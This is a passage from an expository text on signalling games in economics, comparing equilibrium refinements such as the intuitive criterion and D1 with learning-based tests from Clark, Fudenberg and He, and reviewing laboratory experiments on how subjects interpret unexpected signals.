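4. By initial trust, almost all receivers then respond with an action in BR(J, m). The average response α is therefore in ΔBR(J, m), as the equilibrium requires.

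The loss in step 2 has to be strict, because a type that broke even by lying might keep lying all its life, and receivers could then learn to distrust the claim.

The argument shows that, in the settlement game, offering 5 can't remain the usual practice for both types of defendant. Suppose it is, and that a few defendants offer 3 and say "I wasn't negligent". At most a third of plaintiffs can accept 3, because if more did, innocent defendants would switch to it. A negligent defendant gains from offering 3 only if more than three quarters accept, so experienced negligent defendants don't offer it. Few plaintiffs then ever hear the false claim, so nearly all of them trust the claim and accept, which contradicts the limit of one third.

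So learning rules out the same equilibrium as D1, as long as plaintiffs discover the truth even when they accept. It doesn't need the doubtful step in D1's speech. Plaintiffs believe the claim because almost none of them has met a defendant who lied. Negligent defendants may well start lying once plaintiffs accept low offers, but by then the practice of offering 5 has already broken down.

The converse of the theorem is false, since some justified communication equilibria are not learning-stable. One reason is that receivers in a justified communication equilibrium may use a strategy that is sometimes worse than another and never better, while receivers who rule nothing out never do.

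### A hiring game in which learning is stricter than D1

Clark and Fudenberg compare their test with D1 in two hiring games. In both, the sender is a firm that knows whether its quality is high, medium or low and decides whether to hire a worker. The worker is the receiver and chooses how hard to work. If the firm doesn't hire, both players get 0. The table shows the payoffs from hiring in the first game, with the firm's listed first.

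| Firm's quality | High effort | Medium effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16, 2 | 1, 0 | −2, −1 |
| Medium | 8, 0 | 6, 1 | −4, 0 |
| Low | 4, −1 | 1, 0 | −1, 1 |

The worker wants to match effort to the firm's quality. Every firm gains from hiring if the worker makes a high or medium effort, and loses if the effort is low. In one equilibrium no firm hires, because a hired worker would assume the firm was low-quality and make a low effort.

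The intuitive criterion permits this belief, since a low-quality firm would gain from hiring a hard worker. D1 also permits it, because no single other type is eager to hire every time a low-quality firm is willing to. Two possible responses show why:

| Worker's response | High-quality firm | Medium-quality firm | Low-quality firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High effort with probability 1/4, otherwise low | 2.5 | −1 | 0.25 |
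| Medium effort with probability 3/5, otherwise low | −0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |

In each case the low-quality firm gains and one of the better firms loses. Wolitzky shows that this hiring game has an equilibrium that passes D1 but fails NWBR.

Yet whenever a low-quality firm is willing to hire, at least one of the better types is eager to. Suppose the worker makes a high effort with probability x, a medium effort with probability y and a low effort with probability z. A low-quality firm gets 4x + y − z from hiring. Now add one fifth of the high-quality firm's payoff to 0.15 times the medium-quality firm's payoff:

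0.2(16x + y − 2z) + 0.15(8x + 6y − 4z) = 4.4x + 1.1y − z.

This sum is larger than the low-quality firm's payoff unless the worker always makes a low effort, in which case all three firms lose. So if the low-quality firm at least breaks even, the sum is positive and one of the better firms must make a profit. The low-quality firm is therefore not justified.

High-quality and medium-quality firms are both justified types. If 15% of workers made a high effort and the rest a low one, only a high-quality firm would gain from hiring. If 45% made a medium effort and the rest a low one, only a medium-quality firm would gain. A worker who is sure that the firm isn't low-quality never makes a low effort, so some message must get the firm a high or medium effort. Every type would then want to hire, so some firms hire in every justified communication equilibrium.

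In the learning model, the message is "we are not a low-quality firm". Workers believe it and make a high or medium effort until they meet a low-quality firm that has used it. Hiring can stay unprofitable only if many workers have met such a firm, which would require experienced low-quality firms to keep hiring and lying. But whenever this at least breaks even for them, one of the better types profits by hiring and saying the same thing, and would have learned to do so.

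This result depends on workers trusting the claim without asking who would want to make it. Under the weaker form of trust in the appendix, the equilibrium without hiring survives, because a low-quality firm would gain if workers believed it was one of the better types.

### A hiring game in which learning is more lenient

In the second game, the worker prefers to make a high effort for both medium-quality and high-quality firms, and a low effort does more harm to a high-quality firm.

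| Firm's quality | High effort | Medium effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16, 2 | 1, 0 | −5, −3 |
| Medium | 8, 1 | 6, 0 | −4, −2 |
| Low | 4, −8 | 1, 0 | −1, 4 |

There is again an equilibrium in which nobody hires. The worker's best response now depends mainly on how likely the firm is to be low-quality. High effort can be optimal only if that probability is at most 1/5, and low effort only if it is at least 1/3. No belief makes both optimal, so no best response mixes them.

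The worker's best response is either a single effort level or a mix of medium effort with high or low effort. If the worker mixes medium and low, a medium-quality firm is willing to hire when the chance of medium effort is at least 40%, while a low-quality firm needs 50% and a high-quality firm about 83%. Any mixed best response that makes one of the other types willing to hire therefore makes the medium-quality firm strictly prefer to hire. D1 requires the worker to conclude that the firm is medium-quality and make a high effort, which would make all three types want to hire, so D1 rejects the equilibrium.

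The answer changes if some workers make a high effort and others a low effort. A low-quality firm breaks even when 20% of workers make a high effort. A high-quality firm needs about 24%, because it loses more from a low effort, and a medium-quality firm needs 33%. If 22% of workers make a high effort, only the low-quality firm gains from hiring. The low-quality firm is therefore justified, and workers may respond to it with a low effort, so the outcome in which nobody hires is a justified communication equilibrium.

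Clark and Fudenberg prove that this outcome is learning-stable for suitable initial beliefs. In their construction, a worker who hears "we are a high-quality firm" for the first time thinks there is a 4/7 chance that the claim is true and a 1/7 chance that the firm is low-quality, so the worker chooses high effort. If the firm turns out to be low-quality, the worker thinks the next firm to make the claim has a 5/11 chance of being low-quality, and chooses low effort.

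Firms therefore face a mixture of trusting newcomers and disillusioned workers. Low-quality firms are the last to stop hiring under that mixture, so most firms that hire are low-quality and the disillusioned workers are right to make low effort. If low-quality firms stopped hiring, no new worker would have a bad experience and hiring would become profitable again. They hire just often enough to prevent this, which leaves about one worker in five making high effort. As workers' lifetimes get longer, it takes fewer hires to disillusion most of them, and the share of firms that hire falls towards zero. Low-quality firms roughly break even from lying, so step 2 of the theorem's proof doesn't apply to them.

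Each worker in this story responds optimally to a single belief. Workers with different experiences believe different things, so their average response isn't optimal for any single belief. D1's assumption that a deviating sender knows what the receiver believes fails here, because a firm can know how workers respond on average without knowing what the next worker has experienced.

### Outcomes that are not perfect Bayesian equilibria

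Differences in belief can even support an outcome that no perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows. In another of Clark and Fudenberg's examples, a sender of type 1 or type 2 can either stay out or go in. Staying out gives both players 0. The table shows the payoffs from going in, with the sender's listed first.

| Type | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | −2, 1 | 1, 0.1 | 1, −1 |
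| Type 2 | 1, −1 | 1, 0.1 | −2, 1 |

The receiver has to choose action 1 at least a third of the time to keep type 1 out, and action 3 at least a third of the time to keep type 2 out. But action 1 is optimal only if the receiver gives type 1 a probability of at least 0.55, and action 3 only if that probability is at most 0.45. No single belief can deter both types, so in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium at least one type goes in.

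However, if half of the receivers expect type 1 and the other half type 2, going in gives each type −0.5 on average, so both stay out. This outcome can be learning-stable. If one type kept going in with a particular message, receivers would learn to recognise that type and would choose the action that hurts it most.

### How the tests compare

Every justified communication equilibrium passes the version of the intuitive criterion that lets a different response deter each type. If a signal is equilibrium dominated for a type, no response makes that type willing to send it, so the type isn't justified unless the signal is dominated for every type. Receivers who consider only justified types therefore choose responses that the criterion also allows. The stricter version, in which one belief has to deter every type, would reject the outcome in which both types stay out.

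Any outcome that passes NWBR is also the outcome of some justified communication equilibrium. Every finite signalling game has an equilibrium that passes NWBR, so every such game also has a justified communication equilibrium. D1 is neither stronger nor weaker than justified communication equilibrium, as the two hiring games show.

| Outcome | Intuitive criterion | D1 | NWBR | Justified communication equilibrium |
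|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both types eat quiche | Fails | Fails | Fails | No |
| Both defendants offer 5 | Passes | Fails | Fails | No |
| Nobody hires, first game | Passes | Passes | Fails | No |
| Nobody hires, second game | Passes | Fails | Fails | Yes |

The test is also at least as strict as *rationality-compatible equilibrium*, an earlier test from *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (2017) that is based on learning without messages. But like the intuitive criterion and D1, it rules out nothing when the sender's only signals are costless messages.

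Stronger trust would make the test stricter. Clark and Fudenberg consider a receiver who has heard only type A make a claim falsely, and who still assumes that the next sender to make it is either telling the truth or is another type A. They show that learning then leads to an iterated test that is stronger than the iterated intuitive criterion and co-divinity.

### Games in which learning supports D1

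Learning and D1 agree in *co-monotonic* games, in which all types of sender rank every mixture in ΔBR(T, m) in the same order. Cho and Sobel's monotonicity condition requires this only for mixed best responses. The second hiring game is monotonic but not co-monotonic. All firms rank the mixtures of neighbouring effort levels that one worker might choose in the same order, but they rank mixtures of high and low effort differently.

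A game is co-monotonic if the sender's payoff has the form

u(t, m, a) = w(t, m) × v(m, a) + k(t, m), where w(t, m) is positive.

Every type of sender then wants v to be as high as possible on average. Spence's model has this form, because every worker wants a higher expected wage and the cost of education doesn't depend on the wage. Several models in which a well-informed firm sells securities to investors also have this form.

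In a co-monotonic game, for any mixture of responses there is a mixed best response that every type likes equally well, so it makes no difference whether receivers share one belief or hold many. Justified communication equilibrium, D1 and NWBR then select the same outcomes. Under Cho and Sobel's further assumptions, they select the Riley outcome, or something close to it if signals come in small steps.

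Clark and Fudenberg give an example in which a firm offers a worker a share of its profits and a fixed wage. Profit equals the worker's effort multiplied by the firm's type, which is 1, 2 or 3 and known only to the firm. In the Riley outcome, every type offers half of its profits. Type 1 adds no fixed wage, type 2 adds 5 and type 3 adds 15, and workers respond with efforts of 10, 20 and 30. Every type would like workers to believe "your effort is worth three times as much here", so saying it is not enough. The fixed wage makes the statement credible because a type 2 firm would gain nothing by paying 15 to pass for type 3.

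### How far this answers the Stiglitz critique

In a learning population, experience supports both beliefs that Zeng finds incompatible. Suppose again that one worker in ten is a low type and that everyone pools at zero education. Employers pay 1.9 for no education because nine in ten of the uneducated workers they have met were high types. They pay 2 to a worker who has 0.15 units of education and says "I'm a high type" because hardly any employers have heard this from a low type. Employers don't have to work out what a deviation ought to mean or how it changes the meaning of having no education, so there is no chain of inference to cut short. As Wolitzky notes, senders do send the unexpected signals while they are learning, and this experience determines what the signals mean.

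Low types may still follow once many high types have left, as the critique predicts. But pooling at zero still can't last, because the low types follow only after the population has moved away from it. The same argument then applies to the new pool. Clark and Fudenberg accurately say that they "sidestep" the critique, since they ask which outcomes can last and don't trace where a population goes after leaving an outcome that can't. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that workers who start out pooling would ever reach the Riley outcome.

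Clark and Fudenberg acknowledge that their learning-stable outcomes, like the Riley outcome, change abruptly when a rare type appears. This happens because they hold each type's share fixed while lifetimes grow, so receivers eventually become familiar with even the rarest type. If one worker in a million is a low type and an employer hires only a few hundred people, the long-lifetime limit is a poor guide to what the employer will have learned.

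## When nothing can be said

Clark and Fudenberg's theorem assumes that receivers act on an unfamiliar claim until they have seen it prove false. If receivers lack that trust, or if senders cannot send messages at all, players who learn from experience can stay in an equilibrium that the intuitive criterion rejects. Whether they do depends mainly on how often receivers meet senders who are trying something new.

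### An equilibrium that mistrust can preserve

In Clark and Fudenberg's counterexample, a sender of type 1 or type 2 can go in or stay out. Staying out gives both players 0. The table shows the payoffs from going in, with the sender's listed first.

| Type | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Type 2 | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |

The receiver wants the action to match the type. Type 2 loses 1 by going in, whatever the receiver does, so it always stays out. Type 1 would get 1 from going in if the receiver recognised it. In one equilibrium type 1 goes in and the receiver chooses action 1. In another, both types stay out because the receiver would assume that anyone who went in was type 2 and would choose action 2. That equilibrium fails the intuitive criterion, and the inference is very easy, because only type 1 could gain by going in.

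Now suppose that a population learns to play this game as in Clark and Fudenberg's model, but without messages. Receivers start out thinking that a sender who goes in is probably type 2, so they choose action 2 the first time they see it. Both types staying out is then learning-stable:

1. Suppose that at most a third of receivers would respond with action 1. Going in then gives type 1 an average of at most 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so type 1 is better off staying out.
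2. Young type 1 senders don't know this, and some go in to find out, but these trials take up a negligible share of a long life.
3. Receivers play far fewer matches than senders, so hardly any receiver ever meets a sender who goes in.
4. Receivers who have never met one would respond with action 2. The share who would choose action 1 is therefore close to zero, which is consistent with step 1.

Suppose that half of senders are type 1 and that each goes in 200 times during a life of a million matches. A receiver then sees someone go in about once in 10,000 matches, so if receivers play 100 matches each, only about one in a hundred ever sees it. Even if seeing it once changes a receiver's mind permanently, a type 1 sender who goes in still faces action 2 about 99% of the time.

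Type 2 senders never go in, even as an experiment, so nobody has any evidence for the receivers' belief. The belief lasts because it discourages these senders from going in, and only they could disprove it.

Adding messages makes no difference if receivers choose action 2 whatever the sender says. Type 1 senders can try "I'm type 1" and every other available message, but this only multiplies a limited number of trials by a fixed number of messages. The theorem relies on receivers believing a claim they have never heard made falsely, but here they don't believe the claim even though nobody makes it falsely.

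### What receivers would have to know

Receivers who knew the senders' payoffs and believed senders were rational would never think that type 2 had gone in. Clark and Fudenberg accept that this assumption about receivers, which would eliminate the equilibrium, may be plausible in some settings. But they point out that in some similar examples, the signal is a bad choice for a type only because of how receivers respond to the usual signal.

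Pooling on quiche shows how this can happen. A wimpish sender who expected a duel only after quiche could rationally order beer, so even receivers who know the payoffs may start out thinking that most beer-drinkers are wimpish. These receivers duel the first beer-drinker they meet. Surly senders who try beer get a payoff of 1 instead of 2 and go back to quiche. If senders play many more matches than receivers, few receivers ever learn which type was drinking beer.

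Receivers could rule out the wimpish type from the start only if they knew that senders can count on eating quiche safely. That would mean knowing which equilibrium the population is playing. Clark and Fudenberg reject the assumption that receivers know this, because a theory of how people learn an equilibrium can't assume that they already know it.

The counterexample therefore refutes the general claim that experience leads receivers to the beliefs that the intuitive criterion requires. It doesn't affect the criterion's definition, or the theorem that strategically stable outcomes pass it. The outcome in which both types stay out isn't strategically stable, because it doesn't survive mistakes that come mostly from type 1. In the learning population, only type 1 senders go in, which is the pattern of deviations that should destroy the equilibrium. Strategic stability assumes that receivers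 know this pattern and allow for it, but here most of them never see a deviation.

### When receivers meet the experimenters

In *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*, Fudenberg and He find that learning rules out pooling on quiche even without messages. In their model, senders and receivers live equally long. If receivers in the counterexample also played a million matches, each would meet about 100 senders who went in, all of them type 1. That would be enough to overcome most initial prejudices, and the number of such meetings grows without limit as senders become more patient and experiment more.

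When both types can gain from a signal, the result also depends on which type tries it more. Fudenberg and He introduce their argument with a simple model in which a high-type sender, a low-type sender and a receiver live for ever. In each period the receiver chooses one action, up or down, to use against both senders. Staying out gives 0, and these are the payoffs from going in:

| Type | Up | Down |
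|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 2 | −2, 0 |
| Low | 1, −1 | −3, 0 |

The two types are equally likely, and the receiver prefers up if the probability of the high type is above one third. Both types staying out is an equilibrium if the receiver would put that probability below one third after seeing the sender go in. This equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion, because both types would gain from going in if the receiver chose up. But it fails D1, because the high type is willing to go in when the chance of up is one half, while the low type needs three quarters.

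In one of their numerical cases, both senders start out thinking that the chance of up is about 48%. The receiver expects the high type to go in a quarter of the time and the low type three quarters of the time. Someone who goes in is then the high type with probability 1/4, so the receiver would choose down. If the senders care only about the present, neither ever goes in and nobody learns anything. If they value each period at 92% or more of the one before, the receiver ends up choosing up and the high type ends up always going in. The argument has three steps:

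1. The high type keeps trying at least as long as the low type. Until one of them gives up, they have had the same experience and believe the same things, and going in is always worth 1 more to the high type.
2. The more patient the high type is, the more often it tries, even if the receiver chooses down every time.
3. The receiver sees the high type go in at least as often as the low type, and eventually puts its probability above one third. With these starting beliefs, two periods in which both types go in are enough to raise it from 1/4 to 3/8.

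To extend this to other games, Fudenberg and He define *type compatibility*. A signal is more type-compatible with type t′ than with type t″ if, whenever the receivers' responses to all the signals make it a best choice for t″, it is the only best choice for t′. Beer is more compatible with the surly type because if a wimpish sender is willing to give up quiche to avoid a duel, a surly sender, who likes beer anyway, strictly prefers beer.

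The proof uses the *Gittins index*, a score for each signal that accounts for what the sender could learn by trying it. The score is the highest average payoff per period that the sender can expect from sending the signal repeatedly and choosing when to stop, with later periods counting for less. Sending the signal with the highest score is optimal.

Suppose a sender values each period at 90% of the one before and knows that quiche is safe. The sender thinks it equally likely that receivers always duel beer-drinkers and that they never do. The best way to try beer is to keep drinking it until the first duel. Duels get only about 9% of the weight in the discounted average payoff, because a duel ends the trial at once, whereas without duels it continues. Beer averages 2.82 for a surly sender, who gets 2 from quiche, and 1.82 for a wimpish one, who gets 3 from quiche, so only the surly sender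 tries beer.

The two types may soon hold different beliefs because they try different signals. Fudenberg and He handle this by supposing that a script fixes in advance how receivers will respond the first time a sender uses each signal, the second time, and so on. For any script, the more compatible type makes its first use of the signal, and each later use, no later than the other type does, so it sends the signal at least as often over a lifetime.

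Their main theorem concerns a signal that is more compatible with t′ than with t″ and could bring t′ more than its equilibrium payoff. If people are long-lived and patient, then in any outcome that learning can lead to, receivers must respond to this signal as if the odds of t′ relative to t″ were at least as high as in the prior. Receivers must therefore treat a beer-drinker as at least 90% likely to be surly, so they don't duel, and learning cannot lead to pooling on quiche.

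### What knowledge of payoffs adds

The senders and receivers in that model know nothing about each other's payoffs. In *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games*, Fudenberg and He suppose instead that they know each other's payoffs. Senders then don't try a signal hoping for a response that no receiver would want to give, and receivers never attribute a signal to a type that couldn't have a reason to send it.

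The resulting test is *rationality-compatible equilibrium*. This is a Nash equilibrium in which receivers respond to each signal only with actions that are optimal for some belief that meets two conditions:

- It gives zero probability to every type for which the signal is equilibrium dominated.
- If the signal is more compatible with t′ than with t″, the odds of t′ relative to t″ are no lower than in the prior. Compatibility here takes account only of responses that are optimal for some belief.

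If a signal is equilibrium dominated for every type, neither condition applies, and receivers only have to rule out types that could never want to send it. As in justified communication equilibrium, different receivers may hold different beliefs.

Fudenberg and He prove that if receivers have a unique best response to every signal in use, any outcome that learning can lead to must be a rationality-compatible equilibrium. They also prove that every such equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion. So under this condition, any outcome that learning can lead to passes the criterion, without any need for messages or trust.

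Experience also gives senders a reason to compare a deviation with their equilibrium payoff. A wimpish sender who has eaten quiche many times knows that it gives a payoff of 3. This sender also knows that beer could never give more than 2, and so has no reason to try it. Sobel and colleagues suggested that players might learn the usual responses first, and here that follows from how people learn. Requiring a strictly best response ensures that senders learn the payoff from their usual signal quickly enough. Fudenberg and He can't prove the result without this requirement, but they have no counterexample.

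Learning can eliminate more equilibria when players know the payoffs. In one of Fudenberg and He's examples, a weak type might try a signal hoping for a response that it would like more than the strong type would. If the weak type therefore tries the signal more often, receivers have no reason to read it as a sign of strength. But the response is never optimal for the receiver, so senders who know the receiver's payoffs don't hope for it. The strong type then tries the signal more often, and learning eliminates an equilibrium that might otherwise survive.

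Senders' knowledge of receivers' payoffs can also leave receivers knowing less. In another example, both types get 2 from the usual signal, and an unused signal would give type 1 a payoff of 5 if the receiver chose an action that is never optimal for the receiver. Type 1 senders who don't know that the action is never optimal keep trying the signal, and receivers learn to treat it as coming from type 1. Senders who do know this never try the signal, because the other responses would give neither type more than 1. Receivers then have no experience of the signal, so their response depends on their initial beliefs.

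Fudenberg and He also prove a partial converse. An equilibrium can result from learning, for suitable initial beliefs, if players strictly prefer what they do in equilibrium and every type would do worse by sending any unused signal, under any response that respects the compatibility ranking. In their example, workers of high and low ability are equally common. They can get no degree, a college degree, which both types enjoy, or a PhD, which is unpleasant, especially for low-ability workers. The equilibrium in which everyone goes to college and gets a medium wage meets these conditions, and gives the two types payoffs of 8 and 7.

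Everyone taking a PhD, with payoffs of 4 and 2, is also a rationality-compatible equilibrium, because employers may assume that anyone without a PhD has low ability. But it doesn't meet the sufficient condition, so the theorems don't show whether learning could preserve it. Both equilibria pass D1.

### Which assumptions make the difference

Whether receivers learn what an unusual signal means depends on how often they see it. If type t has prior probability π(t) and each of its senders tries the signal k times in a lifetime, a receiver can expect to meet a type t sender trying it

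π(t) × k × R/S

times, where R and S are the numbers of matches that receivers and senders play. With equal lifetimes, R/S is 1, so this number grows as senders become patient and k rises. In Clark and Fudenberg's model, R/S falls towards zero before k can rise, so receivers see almost nothing. This protects honest claims, because receivers hardly ever hear beginners' lies. But it also protects unfounded suspicions, because receivers hardly ever meet the senders who would disprove them. Their first reaction to something unfamiliar then decides the outcome, which is why initial trust matters so much.

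| Assumption | *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* | *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* | Clark and Fudenberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | None | None | One for every claim |
| Matches in a lifetime | Equal | Equal | Many more for senders |
| Senders' initial beliefs about different signals | Independent | Independent | May be related |
| Knowledge of the other side's payoffs | None | Both sides | Not needed |
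| Receivers' initial trust | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| What learning implies | Odds respect type compatibility | Rationality-compatible equilibrium, if receivers' usual responses are strictly best | Justified communication equilibrium |

People can get evidence from data about how others have played as well as from a long life, and Fudenberg and He's main result also holds if some people have access to such data. In the counterexample, a receiver who could consult other receivers' records would find that everyone who had ever gone in was type 1. The equilibrium therefore depends on receivers having only their own short histories to rely on.

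The Gittins index needs independent beliefs because it treats each signal as a separate gamble. It no longer works if a sender thinks that receivers who leave quiche-eaters alone are especially likely to duel beer-drinkers. The sender then learns about how receivers respond to beer by eating quiche, so types that have eaten different amounts of quiche can disagree about beer even if neither has tried it. Clark and Fudenberg's theorem doesn't need independence.

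Clark and Fudenberg note that Fudenberg and He's test, rationality-compatible equilibrium, reduces to the intuitive criterion if each combination of a signal and a message counts as a separate signal. Receivers might respond identically to two messages sent with beer, so neither combination can be strictly best for the surly type. The test then loses its compatibility ranking and only excludes equilibrium-dominated types.

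### Outcomes that last without trust

Some outcomes are learning-stable even in Clark and Fudenberg's model without initial trust. In Proposition C1, Clark and Fudenberg show that this is true of a justified communication equilibrium, whatever people initially believe, as long as they rule nothing out and the following conditions hold:

- All types rank the receiver's mixed best responses to a signal in the same order, and no type is indifferent between two of them.
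- Each type strictly prefers its own signal to every other, and receivers have a single, strictly best response to whatever senders usually do.
- Every type would strictly lose by sending an unused signal if receivers responded optimally to any belief about the justified types.

Pooling on beer meets these conditions. If the sender chooses quiche, the only justified belief is that the sender is wimpish, so the justified response is a duel, which deters both types from choosing quiche.

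If receivers start out trusting and leave quiche-eaters alone, wimpish senders eat quiche, and receivers learn to duel quiche-eaters. The longer receivers live, the smaller the share of wimpish senders needed to teach them this. If receivers instead start out too suspicious, the senders who would correct their belief avoid quiche.

Proposition C1 shows that an outcome can last, but not that a population will reach it. If receivers are suspicious of beer-drinkers and play few matches, pooling on quiche and pooling on beer are both learning-stable. Which one the population reaches may depend on where it started.

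Pooling at zero education can also last without trust if one worker in ten is a low type and workers can choose only between no education and one full unit, as in an earlier example. Neither type could gain from the unit, whatever employers believed about educated workers.

### Why learning without messages falls short of D1

In Fudenberg and He's simple example, patient learning breaks up an equilibrium that D1 rejects and the intuitive criterion accepts. This seems to support D1, but the result depends on high types being common enough. If only a quarter of senders are high types, D1 still requires the receiver to be certain that a sender who goes in is the high type. Type compatibility requires only that the receiver assign this a probability of at least one quarter, and down is the best response to any probability below one third. The compatibility criterion therefore no longer rejects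 the equilibrium. In this respect it resembles divinity, and Fudenberg and He prove that every divine equilibrium is rationality-compatible.

Learning can even lead receivers to suspect the type that D1 excludes, because the type that gains more from a signal may be busy trying a different one. Fudenberg and He give an example with three signals and two possible responses. These are the sender's payoffs:

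| Signal and response | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, action 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, action 2 | −1 | −1 |
| B, action 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B, action 2 | −1 | −1 |
| C, action 1 | 5 | 0 |
| C, action 2 | −3 | −2 |

Two thirds of senders are type 1. After A or B, receivers prefer action 1 for type 1 and action 2 for type 2, and after C they prefer the reverse. In one equilibrium, all senders send A, and receivers respond to A with action 1 and to the other signals with action 2.

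Type 1 is willing to switch to B if the chance of action 1 is at least one third, while type 2 needs at least one half. D1 therefore attributes B to type 1, and the best response to type 1 is action 1, so D1 rejects the equilibrium, as does divinity. But young senders may think that both responses are equally likely after every signal. Type 1 then expects 0.5 from B and 1 from C, so it prefers C to B, while type 2 expects 0 from B and −1 from C, so it prefers B to C. Receivers might then see B mainly from type 2. The equilibrium is rationality-compatible, although Fudenberg and He don't show that learning leads to it.

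Spence's model has the same problem on a larger scale, because a worker could always choose a different level of education. Even if some pattern of wages makes one unit the best choice for a low type, a higher type may prefer two units for a better wage. Only the lowest and highest possible levels of education are more compatible with one type than another.

This often doesn't matter with two types, because equilibrium dominance is enough to reject pooling at zero if education can vary finely, but it does matter with three. In the earlier example where the lower two types pool, D1 rejects the equilibrium because the middle type is the most willing to take one unit. But one unit isn't equilibrium dominated for any type, and type compatibility doesn't rank the types there, so employers may still assume that a worker who takes it is a low type, and the equilibrium is rationality-compatible.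 It could not last if workers could say "I'm not a low type" and employers trusted them until they had met one who lied.

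## What experimental subjects infer from unexpected signals

Laboratory tests of the intuitive criterion usually give subjects a game with two equilibria, one of which fails the criterion, and count how often they play each. The counts don't show how subjects reached an equilibrium. A receiver may work out who could gain from an unusual signal, or may just remember who sent it last time. Experiments are most informative when reasoning and experience lead to different equilibria.

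### When early play points the other way

Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt tested the intuitive criterion in a 1992 paper, *An Experimental Test of Equilibrium Dominance in Signaling Games*. An earlier version of their work used the beer-quiche game. Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990) report in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games* that the two types of sender in that earlier version tended to choose different signals, although both of the game's equilibria are pooling.

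If surly senders start with beer and wimpish ones with quiche, receivers get evidence about both breakfasts and learn to duel quiche-eaters. Wimpish senders then switch to beer. Subjects can therefore reach the outcome that the intuitive criterion selects without anyone asking what a deviation means.

In *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, Brandts and Holt (1993) changed the payoffs without changing the set of equilibria. This altered how play adjusted, and with some payoffs subjects reached the less refined equilibrium more often. A modified beer-quiche game can show how this might happen. The sender's payoffs below are illustrative and don't come from the experiment. The receiver's payoffs are the usual ones, and nine in ten senders are again surly.

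| Type and breakfast | Receiver duels | Receiver does not duel |
|---|---|---|
| Surly, beer | 0 | 3 |
| Surly, quiche | 1.5 | 2 |
| Wimpish, beer | 1.5 | 2 |
| Wimpish, quiche | 0 | 3 |

Pooling on quiche still fails the intuitive criterion, because a wimpish sender gets 3 from it and could get at most 2 from beer. But if new senders have no idea what receivers will do and treat a duel as a coin toss, a surly sender expects 1.5 from beer and 1.75 from quiche, and chooses quiche. A wimpish sender expects the reverse and chooses beer.

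Receivers learn to duel beer-drinkers and leave quiche-eaters alone, so wimpish senders switch to quiche, and everyone now eats it. Receivers remember that beer came from wimpish senders, so their experience supports the belief that the criterion rules out.

Subjects in the original game could have reached the equilibrium by reasoning as the criterion requires or through experience in earlier rounds. If they reasoned this way, changing the early rounds shouldn't change where they end up. Brandts and Holt found that it did, which favours experience as the explanation, though some subjects may have reasoned that way and been outnumbered. They found the same pattern in games where the less refined equilibrium isn't sequential, so experience can also sustain an equilibrium that relies on a response no belief would justify.

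Anderson and Camerer (2000), in *Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Sender-Receiver Signaling Games*, reanalysed Brandts and Holt's data to test models of learning. A model in which subjects form beliefs from past play and respond to them, as in Brandts and Holt's explanation, correctly predicted which way subjects would switch but not how fast. A model that also gives weight to the payoffs subjects actually received predicted the speed much better. The data therefore support learning from history, though not through beliefs alone.

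David Cooper, Susan Garvin and John Kagel studied a game in which a monopolist's output can signal its costs to a possible competitor. Their *Signalling and Adaptive Learning in an Entry Limit Pricing Game* (1997) reports that play changed gradually. Monopolists tended to start with the output that would have been best if no competitor were watching. High-cost monopolists then began to copy low-cost ones, and competitors responded by entering more often. Low-cost monopolists did not move to outputs that set them apart until after entry had increased. Subjects who had worked through the criterion's argument in advance could have separated from the start.

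### Testing one refinement after another

Banks and colleagues built six games, each with two pooling equilibria that differ by a single step in the sequence of refinements. They ran 13 sessions. Six subjects played in each period, and each game usually lasted ten periods. Subjects got a new random partner and role every period, and each sender rolled a die to determine their type, with two types equally likely. Subjects knew the payoffs but saw only the results of their own matches. The instructions used neutral labels, with "X" choosing a row and then "Y" choosing a column. Each payoff point was worth 25 cents, and average earnings were about $20.

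These are the shares of outcomes in the last five of the ten periods:

| Test that only one equilibrium passes | Equilibrium that passes | Equilibrium that fails | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential equilibrium | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Intuitive criterion | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| Divinity | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| Universal divinity | 37% | 32% | 31% |
| Never a weak best response | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| Strategic stability | 56% | 6% | 38% |

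The intuitive criterion does well in the game designed to test it. Its lead was 53% to 13% in the first five periods and grew with practice. When one group of six played another ten periods, every outcome was the one the criterion selects.

The payoffs suggest a simpler explanation than the criterion. These are the payoffs for the two signals used in equilibrium, with the sender's first. (A third signal was also available.)

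| Type and signal | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, signal A | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Type 2, signal A | 1, 0 | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Type 1, signal B | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Type 2, signal B | 0, 1 | 3, 1 | 2, 6 |

In the equilibrium that fails, both types send B and the receiver chooses action 3, so type 1 gets 3 and type 2 gets 2. Type 1 could get at most 2 by sending A. The criterion therefore requires a receiver who sees A to be certain that the sender is type 2 and to choose action 2. That would give type 2 a payoff of 3, so type 2 would do better to switch to A.

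But action 2 is also the cautious response to A, because it gives the receiver a payoff of 2 whichever type sent A. A receiver should choose another action only if at least two-thirds sure that the sender is type 1. In the last five periods, 63 of the 65 receivers who saw A chose action 2, but they could have chosen it without any view about who would gain from sending A.

Type 2 senders could also have chosen A without following the argument. If they thought the receiver was equally likely to choose each action, they would expect a payoff of 2 from A and about 1.67 from B. In the last five periods, 90% of type 2 senders chose A, compared with half of type 1 senders. The experiment rules out random play, but it can't show whether subjects followed the criterion or these rules of thumb.

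D1 did worse. With only two types, universal divinity and D1 exclude the same types, so the game that tests universal divinity also tests D1. The equilibrium that D1 rejects gives both sender types a payoff of 3, and the one it selects gives them 2. Subjects played the two equilibria about equally often. In the one group that continued for 20 periods, the rejected equilibrium accounted for 47% of play in the second half and the selected one for 23%.

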